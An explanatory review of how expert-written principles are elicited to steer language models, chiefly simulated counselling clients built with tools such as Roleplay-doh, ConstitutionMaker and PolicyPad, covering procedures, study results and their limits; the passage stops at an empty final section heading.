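# Eliciting Principles from Human Experts to Steer Language Models: Methods, Study Designs and Evidence of Effect

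## What expert principles are and why they are added to a prompt

Expert principles are short, plain-language rules that experts in a field supply to guide a language model's behaviour. A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt, which is the text a person gives it. Adding principles to the prompt changes how the model behaves without changing the model itself. Researchers have studied this method most closely in counsellor training, where a model plays a client so that beginners can practise without risk to real clients.

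A counsellor who wants a practice partner for her trainees might write a paragraph about a client who was hard to help and instruct a model to play him. In *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), 25 counselling experts did roughly this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023. The model stayed in role well enough, but its simulated clients announced their feelings, whereas real patients, as one counsellor put it, "display their current emotional state in their manner of speech". They also laid out their problems in good order without much prompting, though getting a real client to share can be "as challenging as pulling teeth", and they took advice too willingly. Some counsellors had written "reluctant" or "not talkative" into the description, and the model still played an open, chatty client. A fuller description may not fix this, because the model lacked an instruction about what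 a reluctant client does when a trainee offers him advice.

### The terms, with an example

A simulated agent is a language model playing a person. An AI patient is a simulated agent that plays someone seeking help and is used to train counsellors or clinicians. A principle is a plain-language rule for how the model should behave, and often when. A constitution is the list of principles that governs one model or simulated agent. The scenario is the written description of the person and situation, and a scenario-only prompt contains the scenario but no principles. The agent's creator is the expert who wrote its scenario and principles.

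A counsellor who tried out an early version of Roleplay-doh, the tool that Louie and colleagues built, produced this pair, condensed here:

| Scenario | Principles |
|---|---|
| The holidays are over and you feel abandoned. Other people were with their families; you and your parents are not speaking. You think this unjust and have no wish to make peace. | 1. If someone makes a suggestion, do not accept it straight away. Ask whether it could work, or say you are unsure it suits you. |
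| | 2. When you voice a doubt or fear, stay with it and let the conversation explore it before any talk of solutions. |

The scenario gives the facts and even an attitude, but it doesn't specify what the man does when a trainee asks whether he has thought of ringing his mother. The first principle does. It is a conditional principle, meaning that it applies only when something specified happens in the conversation. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) collected 79 principles that eight designers and software engineers wrote for chatbots of their own choosing. Some applied at every turn ("Limit responses to 20 words"), while others depended on the whole conversation so far, the user's latest message, or what the chatbot was about to do. Principle adherence, which measures how far replies follow the principles, therefore counts only those that apply at that moment.

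Constitutions tend to get longer. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same lonely man as one of 30 AI patients with whom graduate psychotherapy students practised by voice. He is now 35 and American, and his constitution has eight principles. The added principles require him to keep replies to three sentences at most, avoid repeating the same emotion words, and be less good at recognising his own problems.

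### From training rules to prompt rules

The word "constitution" comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote roughly ten principles, had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and trained on the results. They say they chose the principles themselves "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they thought a wider group should choose them again, taking into account the intended use and place of deployment.

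Petridis and colleagues, at Google, instead let a chatbot's users write its principles, and put the principles into the prompt rather than using them for training. A rule in a prompt takes effect on the next reply, and its author can quickly delete it if it doesn't work well. Louie and colleagues then had counsellors write the principles, and kept them in the prompt because this made each round of testing quicker and cheaper. However, a model can ignore a rule in its prompt or apply it at the wrong moment. This happened often enough that Louie and colleagues added a checking step.

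The word "constitution" now also has a broader sense. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a move away from a simple list towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. An AI patient's constitution is still a list, and usually a short one, with a median of five principles in the Roleplay-doh study.

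### Other ways to use what experts know

Preference labels are the standard alternative to written principles. A person marks the better of two replies, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of reply people marked. Bai and colleagues put the usual requirement at tens of thousands of labels. At one minute each, 20,000 labels would take more than 300 hours, which is a lot of time for a counsellor to spend on a simulated patient modelled on one client. Nobody can read that many labels and say what they add up to, so a supervisor can't review them and object to a particular rule, as they could with a list of five.

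Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, would teach a model a client's manner of speaking more directly, and it can work very well where examples exist. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a small model on the human side of 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. A detector of machine-written text rated its messages 80% likely, on average, to be human. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, averaged 3% when prompted to act as a user, even though the prompt asked for occasional typos and for requests spread over several turns. Therapy has no comparable archive because transcripts of real sessions are kept private.

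Published case reports offer a partial way round that obstacle. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built 500 client profiles from more than 1,500 reports that counsellors had published with their clients' consent. But a case report is a professional's summary, with much more detail on what happened to the client than on how the client answers an awkward question. Wang and colleagues still brought in ten psychologists, whose feedback became principles for the profiles.

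Experts could also edit the prompt themselves. This needs no new data or go-between, but a counsellor may not know which wording will produce the behaviour she wants. Louie and colleagues take this point from earlier research on how people outside AI write prompts; they did not test it on counsellors. The difficulty seems only partly technical. All eight people in the study by Petridis and colleagues had prompting experience but still found principles hard to write. They had to put a gut reaction into words and then turn those words into instructions a chatbot could follow. Rules that specified what should happen and when generally worked better than vague ones.

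The remaining option is for a researcher to rewrite the prompt after the expert tries the AI patient and comments, then have the expert try again. Researchers built several earlier AI patients this way. Each round has to wait for the researcher, and the prompt reflects the researcher's understanding of what the expert meant. Feedback tools such as Roleplay-doh instead use a language model to draft a rule from the expert's comment, which the expert then checks.

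These arguments favor principles for reasons of cost and access, but they don't show that principles produce the best AI patient. Louie and colleagues compared their principle-guided AI patients with ones given only a scenario, not with one fine-tuned on real sessions. A clinic with a large set of consented transcripts would therefore have good reason to try fine-tuning first.

### What an expert can add

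Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about depression and therapy, but they may still need a counsellor's guidance. This is partly because companies train chat models to be helpful assistants, and the models keep behaving like assistants when they play other roles. Naous and colleagues had models play a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant then said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer, which a real user wouldn't have. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of these tests, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 80%, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily better at playing a role.

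Models that play counselling clients show a similar fault. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, analysed 64 practice chats in which a student played the client and 74 in which a model did, using the same case studies. Explaining and clarifying the problem made up 59% of what the human clients wrote and 45% of what the model wrote, while help and problem-solving made up 11% and 18%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is now old, and the human clients were students acting a part. But Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAct*, also describe the fault as persistent across simulators, whose clients disclose too readily, accept every reframing and settle their central problem in one session. They note that real clients guard painful memories until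 they trust the therapist, and resist in different ways, such as going quiet, changing the subject or pushing back. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) lists further work that finds prompted models too predictable and cooperative to stand in for human users in general.

The remaining reason for adding principles concerns how models portray individual clients. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models filled in psychiatric questionnaires after a one-line instruction stating how severe their condition was. On a nine-question depression form, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while models with the same totals did so for at most 4.5%. Real patients have some symptoms badly and lack others, but the models' answers showed moderate levels of nearly every symptom. Two forms from real people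 with the same score also differed three to nine times as much as two forms from the same model.

A bound from information theory explains why. Simulated patients can differ only through the information about each of them in the prompt or through randomness in the individual answers. A prompt that names one of four severities carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and these models' answers contain little randomness. Adding random noise made the answers more varied, but the symptoms no longer correlated as they do in real people. When the researchers gave a model a real person's symptom profile to put into words in an interview, the answers recovered half to two thirds of the natural variation.

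That experiment did not involve expert principles, and a symptom profile could just as well go into a scenario, but it helps show what the counsellor contributes. A general instruction to be less cooperative might correct some of the assistant's habits, but it could not describe a particular client. One principle from Wang and colleagues, for a closed and disagreeable client, has him refute suggestions stubbornly at the start "but later reveal inner helplessness and emotional fluctuations", a change over time that the label "disagreeable" doesn't convey. In the Roleplay-doh study, counsellors were remembering different people, so those who wrote opposite rules could both be right. The creators of 12 AI patients wrote rules telling the patient to look actively for solutions, and the creators of three wrote the opposite.

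*The Average Patient* tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, and found that larger models and more reasoning reduced the sameness but did not remove it. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how much these problems persist in newer models.

### A realistic person or a well-behaved assistant

Bai and colleagues wrote their principles to make an assistant behave well, but principles for an AI patient often call for behaviour that would be a fault in an assistant. In the psychotherapy course that Louie and colleagues studied, one AI patient is infatuated with his therapist and, under one of his principles, must not admit that this is inappropriate. Another plays down her suicidal thoughts with jokes. Trainees need both patients to behave this way, but a test that rewards helpfulness or candour would give them low scores for it.

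The two aims also call for different judges. Crowdworkers can compare two answers from an assistant and say which is more helpful or less harmful, but only someone who has met real patients can judge whether an AI patient resembles them. The expert who created the AI patient can compare it with the client she remembers, while a third-party judge, meaning an expert who rates a simulated agent that someone else created, can only say whether it is like clients in general. A language model can't safely take over the rating. When Sabour and colleagues removed the step in their simulator that works out the client's reaction before he speaks, an automated judge scored the reduced version higher on all five of their criteria, but human raters scored it lower on all five. High principle adherence doesn't prove that the patient is realistic either, because a model can follow a badly chosen rule exactly.

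Most of the evidence therefore consists of experts' ratings. On a 7-point scale, a person typically rates their agreement with a statement, such as that the AI patient "played the role authentically", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average would rise by 0.5 if, for example, half the raters moved up one point and the rest gave the same rating as before.

In a within-subjects study, every participant rates both versions, so a generous rater raises both scores without biasing the difference between them. However, experience with the first version can affect the rating of the second unless the researchers vary the order.

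Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sabour and colleagues call anything above 0.4 moderate. If nearly all the ratings are fives and sixes, the disagreement expected by chance is also small, so alpha can be low even if raters never differ by more than a point.

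## Eliciting principles from one expert at a time

An expert can often tell that a reply is wrong before she can say which rule it breaks, so ConstitutionMaker and Roleplay-doh start from her reactions to the simulated agent's replies.

### The procedure

In the main study by Louie and colleagues, each counsellor built an AI patient in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. The steps were these:

1. Recall a real client who was hard to support at first. The researchers excluded cases of self-harm and suicide because they did not yet plan to train novices on them.
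2. Write the scenario as instructions to an actor. Five guiding questions cover the client's problem, its backstory, any earlier attempts to get help, the client's emotional state and needs, and what made the conversation difficult.
3. Chat with the scenario-only version for ten minutes, playing the counsellor.
4. Start a new chat with the same scenario, this time for 30 minutes, and react to replies that seem especially right or wrong. "Kudos" is praise with a reason, a critique is a complaint with a reason, and a rewrite is a more lifelike reply in the counsellor's own words.
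5. Have a language model turn the reaction into a principle, read it, and edit it if necessary. The principle then joins the patient's constitution.
6. Rewind the conversation by one reply and let the patient answer again under the new constitution.

For step 5, the model receives the conversation so far, the reply, the counsellor's comment and one worked example. It turns kudos into a rule that would produce similar replies, and a critique into a rule that would prevent the fault. A rewrite comes without a reason, so the model first describes how the new reply differs from the old one, then writes a rule from that difference. Louie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for kudos and critiques and GPT-4 for rewrites. Both models are now old, and a current one might draft better rules, but it would still have to guess a lot from a single comment.

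Step 6 probably shouldn't be skipped, even when time is short. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts revised the criteria that a model used to grade a chatbot's answers. They could not immediately see how their changes affected the grades, and they made only minor edits.

### ConstitutionMaker

Petridis and colleagues devised the three kinds of feedback after watching the eight designers and engineers write principles for 25 minutes with almost no help. The participants had trouble wording the principles. They also found it hard to imagine better replies because the chatbot's were passable, and they could test a principle only by restarting the conversation. ConstitutionMaker therefore shows three candidate replies at every turn and lets the user rewind.

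The researchers call a principle unconditional if it applies at every turn. Unconditional principles set a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), keep the chatbot off certain subjects, or fix the form of its replies. Some conditional principles take several turns to carry out. One rule for a role-playing game required the chatbot to put small obstacles in the player's way and not let him succeed on the first attempt. Rewinding a single reply is a poor test of such a rule. For example, a counsellor could confirm that her simulated client resists the first suggestion and find out only much later that he never stops resisting.

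Petridis and colleagues then compared ConstitutionMaker with writing principles unaided. Fourteen people spent 20 minutes with each version, writing principles for a holiday planner and a meal planner. The unaided version also let people rewind the conversation, but it showed only one reply at a time. The table includes average ratings from the counsellors who used Roleplay-doh, because they later rated nearly the same statements.

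| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | ConstitutionMaker (14 technology workers) | Unaided (the same 14) | Roleplay-doh (25 counsellors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My rules can effectively guide the bot | 5.79 | 4.0 | 6.04 |
| It was easy to turn my feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 | 6.12 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 | 6.3 |
| I had to work very hard mentally | 3.0 | 5.21 | 3.20 |

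Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker, and its advantage over unaided writing was statistically significant on all four statements, but not on a fifth about how diverse their rules were. People also wrote more principles with the tool, 6.78 per chatbot against 4.42, though the researchers had encouraged them to aim for ten in both conditions. These ratings are people's opinions of their own rules, and nobody else judged whether the chatbots had improved. The full version added both extra replies and automatic drafting, so it is unclear how much each helped.

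Of the 95 principles written with ConstitutionMaker, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques, 13 from rewrites and 14 from typing a rule directly. For kudos and critiques, the tool also offers three model-written reasons why a reply is good or bad. Users picked one of these reasons for 37 of the 40 kudos but only 8 of the 28 critiques. Nearly half of all the principles (45 of 95) therefore began as reasons that a model generated about its own reply and the user endorsed.

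This may be harmless for a holiday planner, and one participant said the suggestions helped him see why he disliked an answer. It seems riskier for an AI patient, since the model may judge replies by an assistant's standards. Critiques in the user's own words probably reflect more of the user's knowledge, so a project with little expert time might benefit from asking for those first.

The two versions also led to different mistakes. People writing unaided tended to under-specify. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" when he wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning any meals, and rules like this often changed nothing. People using ConstitutionMaker sometimes over-specified, though less often. One participant gave the chatbot kudos for asking about his budget. The resulting rule was to ask for the budget before offering options, and from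 then on the chatbot asked only about the budget.

All 14 participants worked at a large technology company as designers, engineers, data scientists or user researchers, and had written at least a few prompts before. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may not have known or cared much about planning holidays and meals. The study is decent evidence that help with drafting makes it easier for people who are used to chatbots to write rules, but it couldn't show whether the method captures what an expert knows.

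### Changes for counsellors

Louie and colleagues kept the three kinds of feedback but showed one reply at a time. They reasoned that a counsellor can see how a reply differs from a real patient's without alternatives, and that a single reply feels more like a normal conversation. However, ConstitutionMaker's users valued seeing several replies. One of them noticed that the chatbot should remember her young children only because one reply in three did so. A counsellor with a particular client in mind may need alternatives less, because she can compare the reply with what that client would say, but the researchers did not test one reply against three.

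The other change came from a pilot with six experienced volunteers from 7 Cups, an online peer-support platform, who found the tool easy to use but the task confusing. They had to make an imagined patient "realistic", but the real patients they had met behaved in many different ways. Louie and colleagues therefore asked the next group to recreate a challenging case from memory, so each rule could be judged by whether it was true of that case.

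The 25 counsellors in the main study each produced between one and ten principles, 123 in total. The most common theme was showing emotions in detail, with examples, which appeared in the principles for 19 patients. Fourteen patients had principles about keeping replies short and not sharing too much, and 14 had principles about mistrusting help early on. Nine had principles about being less self-aware and more disorganised, and seven about using colloquial language. Most of these principles concern the patient's manner, which the counsellors had found lacking in the scenario-only patients.

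The counsellors produced one principle every six minutes, about half the rate of the technology workers. Composing a comment about a remembered client probably takes longer than choosing a ready-made one. The counsellors' chats averaged only about 14 messages, and the researchers had to stop them before they ended naturally. Louie and colleagues warn that the lists are therefore incomplete, with gaps most likely in how a client behaves late in a session. They license the code and data for research use only, which matters to anyone who wants to start from the published lists.

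The ratings in the table are high, and counsellors liked that the tool organised their thoughts without their "needing to word it perfectly". But the first author sat in to clear up confusion, and the study had no condition in which counsellors wrote principles unaided. So the only direct evidence that these tools beat unaided writing comes from the 14 technology workers.

Counsellors edited 14 of the 123 principles (11.4%) by hand. That could mean the drafts were good, or that counsellors with half an hour to spend accepted rules that were only roughly right.

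### One conversion in full

Louie and colleagues included an example in their conversion prompts that shows what a roughly right rule can look like. They wrote it themselves, so they also considered it a success.

A client says he has been losing sleep, has no energy and thinks he is failing a lot of people. The helper tells him he is absolutely not failing anyone and is a great, capable and energetic person. The client thanks the helper, agrees that he is great and capable, and feels a lot better. The critique is that the client shouldn't agree so quickly, because overly positive comments meant to cheer a patient up don't work immediately. The resulting principle is to "respond with hesitancy, doubting the significance of that positive perspective" when someone offers encouraging words.

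The principle fixes the reply. With it, the client might wonder whether he really is a great person, as he does in the researchers' rewrite. The principle also generalises sensibly, since it doesn't mention sleep or failing people.

But the principle leaves out two qualifications. The critique was that *overly* positive comments don't work *immediately*, while the principle covers all encouragement and has no time limit. Under the principle, the client should be as doubtful after 40 minutes of good counselling as he was at the start.

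Both losses matter for training. The helper in the example contradicted the patient's feelings and offered general praise, a typical beginner's mistake. Under this rule, the patient would respond with the same doubt to a trainee who first asked what was going wrong and then pointed to something he had handled well. Trainees therefore couldn't learn from his responses to tell good encouragement from bad.

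A version closer to the critique might read: "When someone praises you in general terms before they understand your situation, doubt it. If they have listened and mention something specific you did, you can accept a little of it." This version is longer and requires the model to judge whether the helper has listened. Narrower rules often have this problem, because each added condition is something else the model can get wrong.

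Over-generalisation also happens after a rule is written. *RLVF* (2024) measured it in models that learn from comments in plain language. With existing methods, the better a model followed a comment where it applied, the more it also followed the comment where it didn't apply. Stating a rule's limits won't guarantee that the model follows them, but it does give the model information about where the rule applies.

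The model's rewording can also cause problems even when the meaning seems intact. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested this on expert-written criteria for grading research reports. Including short examples in the criteria increased agreement between an automated grader and human graders, but having a model expand and rephrase the criteria reduced agreement by 15–20%. Grading criteria differ from rules for a patient, but this result is a reason to keep the counsellor's own words where they are clear enough to use.

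The example itself is a further risk, because models often copy from a single example. The prompts for kudos, critiques and rewrites all contain this same conversation, and it leads to the same principle in all three. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), which gave novices practice with AI patients made by this method, quotes a principle that is almost the researchers' own: "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance". A counsellor may well have had the same complaint independently, since many of them wrote about mistrust and hesitation. Still, anyone building such a tool should supply several different examples and check the output for principles that closely resemble them.

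### Repeated feedback and duplicate rules

Some counsellors ended up repeating their feedback. When the patient did not always follow one counsellor's feedback, she gave it again, and Roleplay-doh produced another principle much like the one she already had. The tool turned every comment into a new principle, even when the comment only repeated or refined an earlier one.

The sign is a list in which two or three rules say nearly the same thing. Before adding another, the expert or whoever is helping her should check whether an existing rule already covers the complaint. If one does, the model is failing to follow it, and a duplicate is unlikely to help. (Duplicates can have a duller cause too. In the pilot version, clicking "save" more than once submitted the same feedback repeatedly.)

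Louie and colleagues suggested merging overlapping principles automatically. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) did something similar when it adapted Roleplay-doh to patients with cognitive impairments. The researchers gave kudos, critiques and rewrites over 20 interactions for each kind of impairment, such as memory problems, and a model then combined the feedback into a single set of principles. This should produce fewer duplicates, but if feedback is merged only at the end, the expert can't test each rule as they make it. Merging every few rules may be a better compromise.

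### From one reply to a general rule

Another counsellor found it "hard to think about how to frame the feedback in an overarching way". She knew what was wrong with the reply in front of her, but the tool needed a rule for replies she hadn't seen. When the tool drafted a rule that was slightly off, she had to correct a generalisation she couldn't easily have written herself.

The same difficulty arises outside counselling. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 practitioners adjusted how a model scored records such as résumés and essays. One wanted a local change but the model re-scored everything, and another expected a broad change that affected very few candidates. Similarly, in an AI patient, an over-specified rule contains details from one exchange and has no effect elsewhere, while an over-general one alters replies that were already good.

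Petridis and colleagues proposed having a model ask clarifying questions about vague rules. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, built a tool that asks such questions for a different task, turning descriptions such as "is interesting" into scores for texts. It estimates how many reasonable interpretations a description allows and uses the estimate to decide when to ask. A model could usefully have asked the counsellor whether the client who cheered up too quickly doubts all encouragement or only praise that contradicts him. The counsellor could have answered in a few seconds, and the answer would have restored one of the lost qualifications.

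Collecting examples is a slower but more thorough remedy. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), people built a set of test cases while they revised a prompt, and one participant said that gathering ambiguous cases had made her "consider more detailed criteria". Chopra and colleagues later built a scoring tool on the same idea. Users enter the score they think a record deserves, and the tool tracks how closely the model matches those scores after each change.

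A counsellor could do this with very little equipment. Whenever she criticises a reply, she saves the trainee's message and a note of what the client would have done. She also saves a few exchanges that went well. After each new rule, someone regenerates the replies and checks that the bad ones have improved and the good ones are still good.

The same examples can help to narrow a rule. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for revising principles that a model inferred from people's choices between replies. The prompt contains the principle, some cases it gets wrong and some it gets right, and instructions to add conditions or exceptions that correct the errors and keep the successes. In Roleplay-doh, the model was given only the conversation in which the complaint arose, so it had no cases showing where the rule should stop applying.

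### Conflicting rules

People who comment on one reply at a time can easily contradict themselves. A ConstitutionMaker participant wanted more hotels to choose from and wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decision and wrote a rule requiring exactly one. The chatbot alternated between the two rules, which is the typical sign that rules conflict.

The conflict may be less obvious in an AI patient. One constitution from the Roleplay-doh pilot limits a lonely client to one to three sentences but also requires him to give more specific details about his situation and emotions. In the main study, 19 of the 25 patients had a rule about showing emotions in detail and 14 had one about being brief and not sharing too much, so at least 8 (19 + 14 − 25) had both. Two such rules can coexist if they apply at different moments, for instance if the client is brief until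 he trusts the counsellor. If neither rule specifies when it applies, which one prevails depends on the model.

Petridis and colleagues suggested having a model compare every pair of principles. A list of *n* principles has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a typical AI patient with five principles has 10 pairs, and the longest list in the Roleplay-doh study has 45. A counsellor can check ten pairs herself in a few minutes, and she should, because only she knows whether her client was both terse and forthcoming.

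People need help finding conflicts in longer lists, and asking a chatbot to tidy the whole document isn't reliable. In *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 12 people fitted new information into 30-item lists, using both ChatGPT's document editor and a purpose-built tool that flags possible conflicts for review. The ChatGPT editor missed every conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of them the participant accepted the result without further checks. In separate tests, the purpose-built tool found 1.6 times as many of the real conflicts as a model that read the whole list at once, but it also raised more false alarms. Pilot users had preferred that trade-off because they could dismiss a false alarm at a glance. These tests used GPT-4o, so current models may miss fewer conflicts.

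Software can check rules more strictly if experts are willing to write them in a formal language. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) added a language model to such a checker to help ethicists and lawyers understand and repair conflicts between rules. In a preliminary study with two small groups, the average time to fix an error fell by 63%. Most counsellors' principles would be hard to write this way because terms like "encouraging" have no formal definition.

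Some conflicts between principles appear only in the replies. *Gensors* (2025), which covers rules for monitoring camera images, criticises ConstitutionMaker and similar tools for putting all the principles into one prompt, where users can't see what each one does or whether editing one has weakened another. Its own tool evaluates each criterion separately. That solution doesn't carry over directly to a patient's reply, which has to obey all its rules at once, but switching off one principle and regenerating the same reply gives much of the same information.

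### Interviewing the expert first

Most of these faults arise because the expert builds a general description out of isolated comments. One ConstitutionMaker participant said he would rather go through a whole conversation as the user and analyse it afterwards. *Primer* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for building classroom simulations that puts the main elicitation before any conversation. A model interviews the instructor one question at a time about the lesson, what students already know, their usual misconceptions and what would count as success. It then drafts a design document, which the instructor revises or approves, and another model turns the approved document into prompts for the characters.

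An interview can cover the whole encounter, including a change that should come late, and the instructor sees the whole plan at once, which makes contradictions easier to spot. Mollick and colleagues still describe Primer as experimental and advise against classroom use without further testing. An interview also depends on what the expert thinks to mention. The counsellors who wrote "reluctant" in their scenarios had described their clients as well as they could and discovered what was missing only when the patient answered them.

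## Drafting principles in a group, or inferring them from experts' judgements

An expert working alone can only write rules about what occurs to her, but colleagues can fill some of the gaps. In early 2024, OpenAI brought together nine clinical mental health experts in workshops to write rules for how its models should answer questions about mental health. One of them recalled moments when a colleague "said something that just never occurred to me". Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed these workshops and then built a tool for groups drafting rules like these.

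The rules were for an assistant that talks to the public. They have to suit everyone who uses it, so agreement among experts is valuable in itself. Agreement matters less for an AI patient modelled on one client, which mainly has to satisfy the counsellor who remembers that client.

### The OpenAI workshops

The group held 19 online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes over 15 weeks, though not everyone attended every one. In the earlier weeks, the experts mostly sorted users' messages into categories. Later, they reviewed proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, suggested changes, merged similar rules and voted.

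For most of this time the experts had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see what the rules did. For example, one expert said that playing down a client's feelings can help in therapy, but thought a model would struggle to judge when to do it. The group wrote a rule against doing so and never found out whether the rule worked or had side effects. The experts could have tried their rules in a public chatbot, but Feng and colleagues never saw any of them do so, perhaps because the experts were busy or didn't know how to give a chatbot standing instructions.

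The experts also spent a lot of time on wording. The facilitators thought a language model could do much of this later if the experts supplied enough of the substance. That seems right for category labels, but it seems riskier for rules, because rewording can drop the qualifications that made a rule correct.

Discussion improved once the experts had example conversations between a user and a chatbot, which the researchers call scenarios. When one user mentioned dark thoughts, an expert wanted the model to ask how severe they were, how long the user had felt this way and what support the user had. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10, and a third wanted to know what the user could afford to pay for therapy. Experts also noticed recurring mistakes, which were obvious candidates for rules. The researchers didn't count or grade the rules written with and without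 examples, so the improvement was observed but not measured.

### A procedure for groups

PolicyPad combines a shared document with a model that follows whatever rules the document currently contains. Feng and colleagues developed it with the same experts during the last three workshops. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The group reads a few realistic example conversations. In the later evaluation, groups had five for each task.
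2. It agrees on quality criteria for the rules. The researchers supplied three to start with: rules should be clear and precise, any limits on when they apply should be explicit, and they should draw on real professional practice.
3. The experts draft rules together in the document.
4. Each expert tests the rules privately, by regenerating a reply or continuing one of the conversations in a sidebar the others can't see.
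5. Anyone can bring a doubtful reply into the shared document, where the group edits it. A model then drafts a rule from the edit, much as Roleplay-doh does with a rewrite.
6. The group saves the rules. The tool regenerates the latest reply in every example conversation and flags quality criteria that the rules may not meet. The group then revises and tests again.

Private testing lets each expert pursue her own worries before she hears what the others think. Experts can also write trial rules in a marked block of the document, and the model ignores these rules until the group accepts them. Most of this procedure needs only a shared document and a chatbot that accepts standing instructions. A group writing rules for AI patients could use exchanges between trainees and patients as its examples.

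The quality criteria were useful for prompting debate. Several lawyers objected to the criterion about professional practice because lawyers' ethical rules don't bind software. One pointed out that if they did, the model couldn't suggest answers at all. Some groups added their own criteria. As its list grew, one group of lawyers added the criterion that no two rules should conflict.

The groups accepted every rule that the model drafted from their edits. One expert said the suggestions gave the group ideas even when they weren't "dead on". Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right, as it was with the counsellors who edited few of their drafts.

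### What the evaluation found

The evaluation involved 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts, in eight groups of two to four. Each group did two 25-minute rule-writing tasks, one with PolicyPad and one with a simpler tool. One task covered the model's tone and the other firm limits on its behaviour, and the researchers varied the order of both tools and tasks. The simpler tool had the same shared document and the same model, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. It had no quality criteria or built-in example conversations, although groups could ask for a list of the users' opening messages.

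The main result is the number of rules that were new. The research team used OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 to compare each rule with OpenAI's Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. The model made the comparison three times, each with a different definition of novelty. Two members of the team then reviewed the rules classified as new all three times and made the final decision. If they couldn't agree after discussion, they counted the rule as not new.

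By this measure, 40 of the rules written with PolicyPad were new (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the simpler tool (18.2%). These figures imply totals of about 77 and 55 rules. One new rule had the model ask which jurisdiction a user is in before giving a full legal answer. Another had the model give crisis contacts "succinctly and without much additional text" when someone is very distressed.

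There are several reasons to interpret the difference cautiously. Two of the three comparison documents were written for general assistants, so a rule about a specific therapy technique is likely to count as new. PolicyPad's third criterion specified that kind of rule, which may have mattered more than the software. The two judges also disagreed a lot at first, mainly about what novelty meant. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters that is read like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41. Five of the ten mental health experts had also taken part in the workshops that produced PolicyPad.

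Other experts rated the PolicyPad rules no higher. After the sessions, each group rated another group's rules from its own field on a 5-point scale, and both versions scored 4 for covering important considerations and 4 for agreement. Participants thought the model's replies improved as they worked, but no independent judge compared the replies. The study therefore suggests that a structured session helps experts write rules that existing documents lack, but it doesn't show whether those rules make a model behave better.

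### What a group costs, and what it may hide

Group drafting took slightly more expert time per rule than Roleplay-doh. The 22 experts spent a combined 550 minutes on about 77 PolicyPad rules, or about seven minutes per rule, while counsellors using Roleplay-doh took about six. Most of the extra time and expense came from organising and running the PolicyPad sessions, which needed a 15-minute demonstration, a facilitator and a 90-minute slot when three professionals were free. The researchers paid each participant $150, or $3,300 in total.

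Keeping experts involved for longer is harder. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes a team that worked with teaching experts for 12 weeks. The experts got tired of repetitive tasks, and some worried about having their knowledge built into training data. A few well-prepared group sessions may therefore be more productive than weekly meetings.

Groups can also agree too quickly, which is harder to notice. Feng and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged each other, possibly out of politeness towards new collaborators. But the mental health groups differed from one another over whether the model should act like a therapist, and over how much empathy it should show before it had properly assessed the user. Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to recommend legal action, while others didn't mind. Researchers who convened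 only one group might have mistaken its view for the whole profession's.

Groups can take simple precautions against this. Before any discussion, each member can write down what the model should do in each example conversation. The group can also record rejected rules and who wanted them, and if the budget allows, a project can run two groups separately. For disagreements that persist, Feng and colleagues suggest another session with examples chosen to reveal them. People who disagree about whether a model should "act like a therapist" may still agree about what it should do in a particular case.

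Drafting principles in a group seems worth the effort when they will apply widely, for instance to how all of a clinic's AI patients respond when a trainee asks about suicide. It seems a poor way to recreate one particular client, because colleagues who never met him can only suggest what similar clients usually do. Their suggestions would push the AI patient towards the typical case, which models already portray too often.

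### Inferring principles from choices

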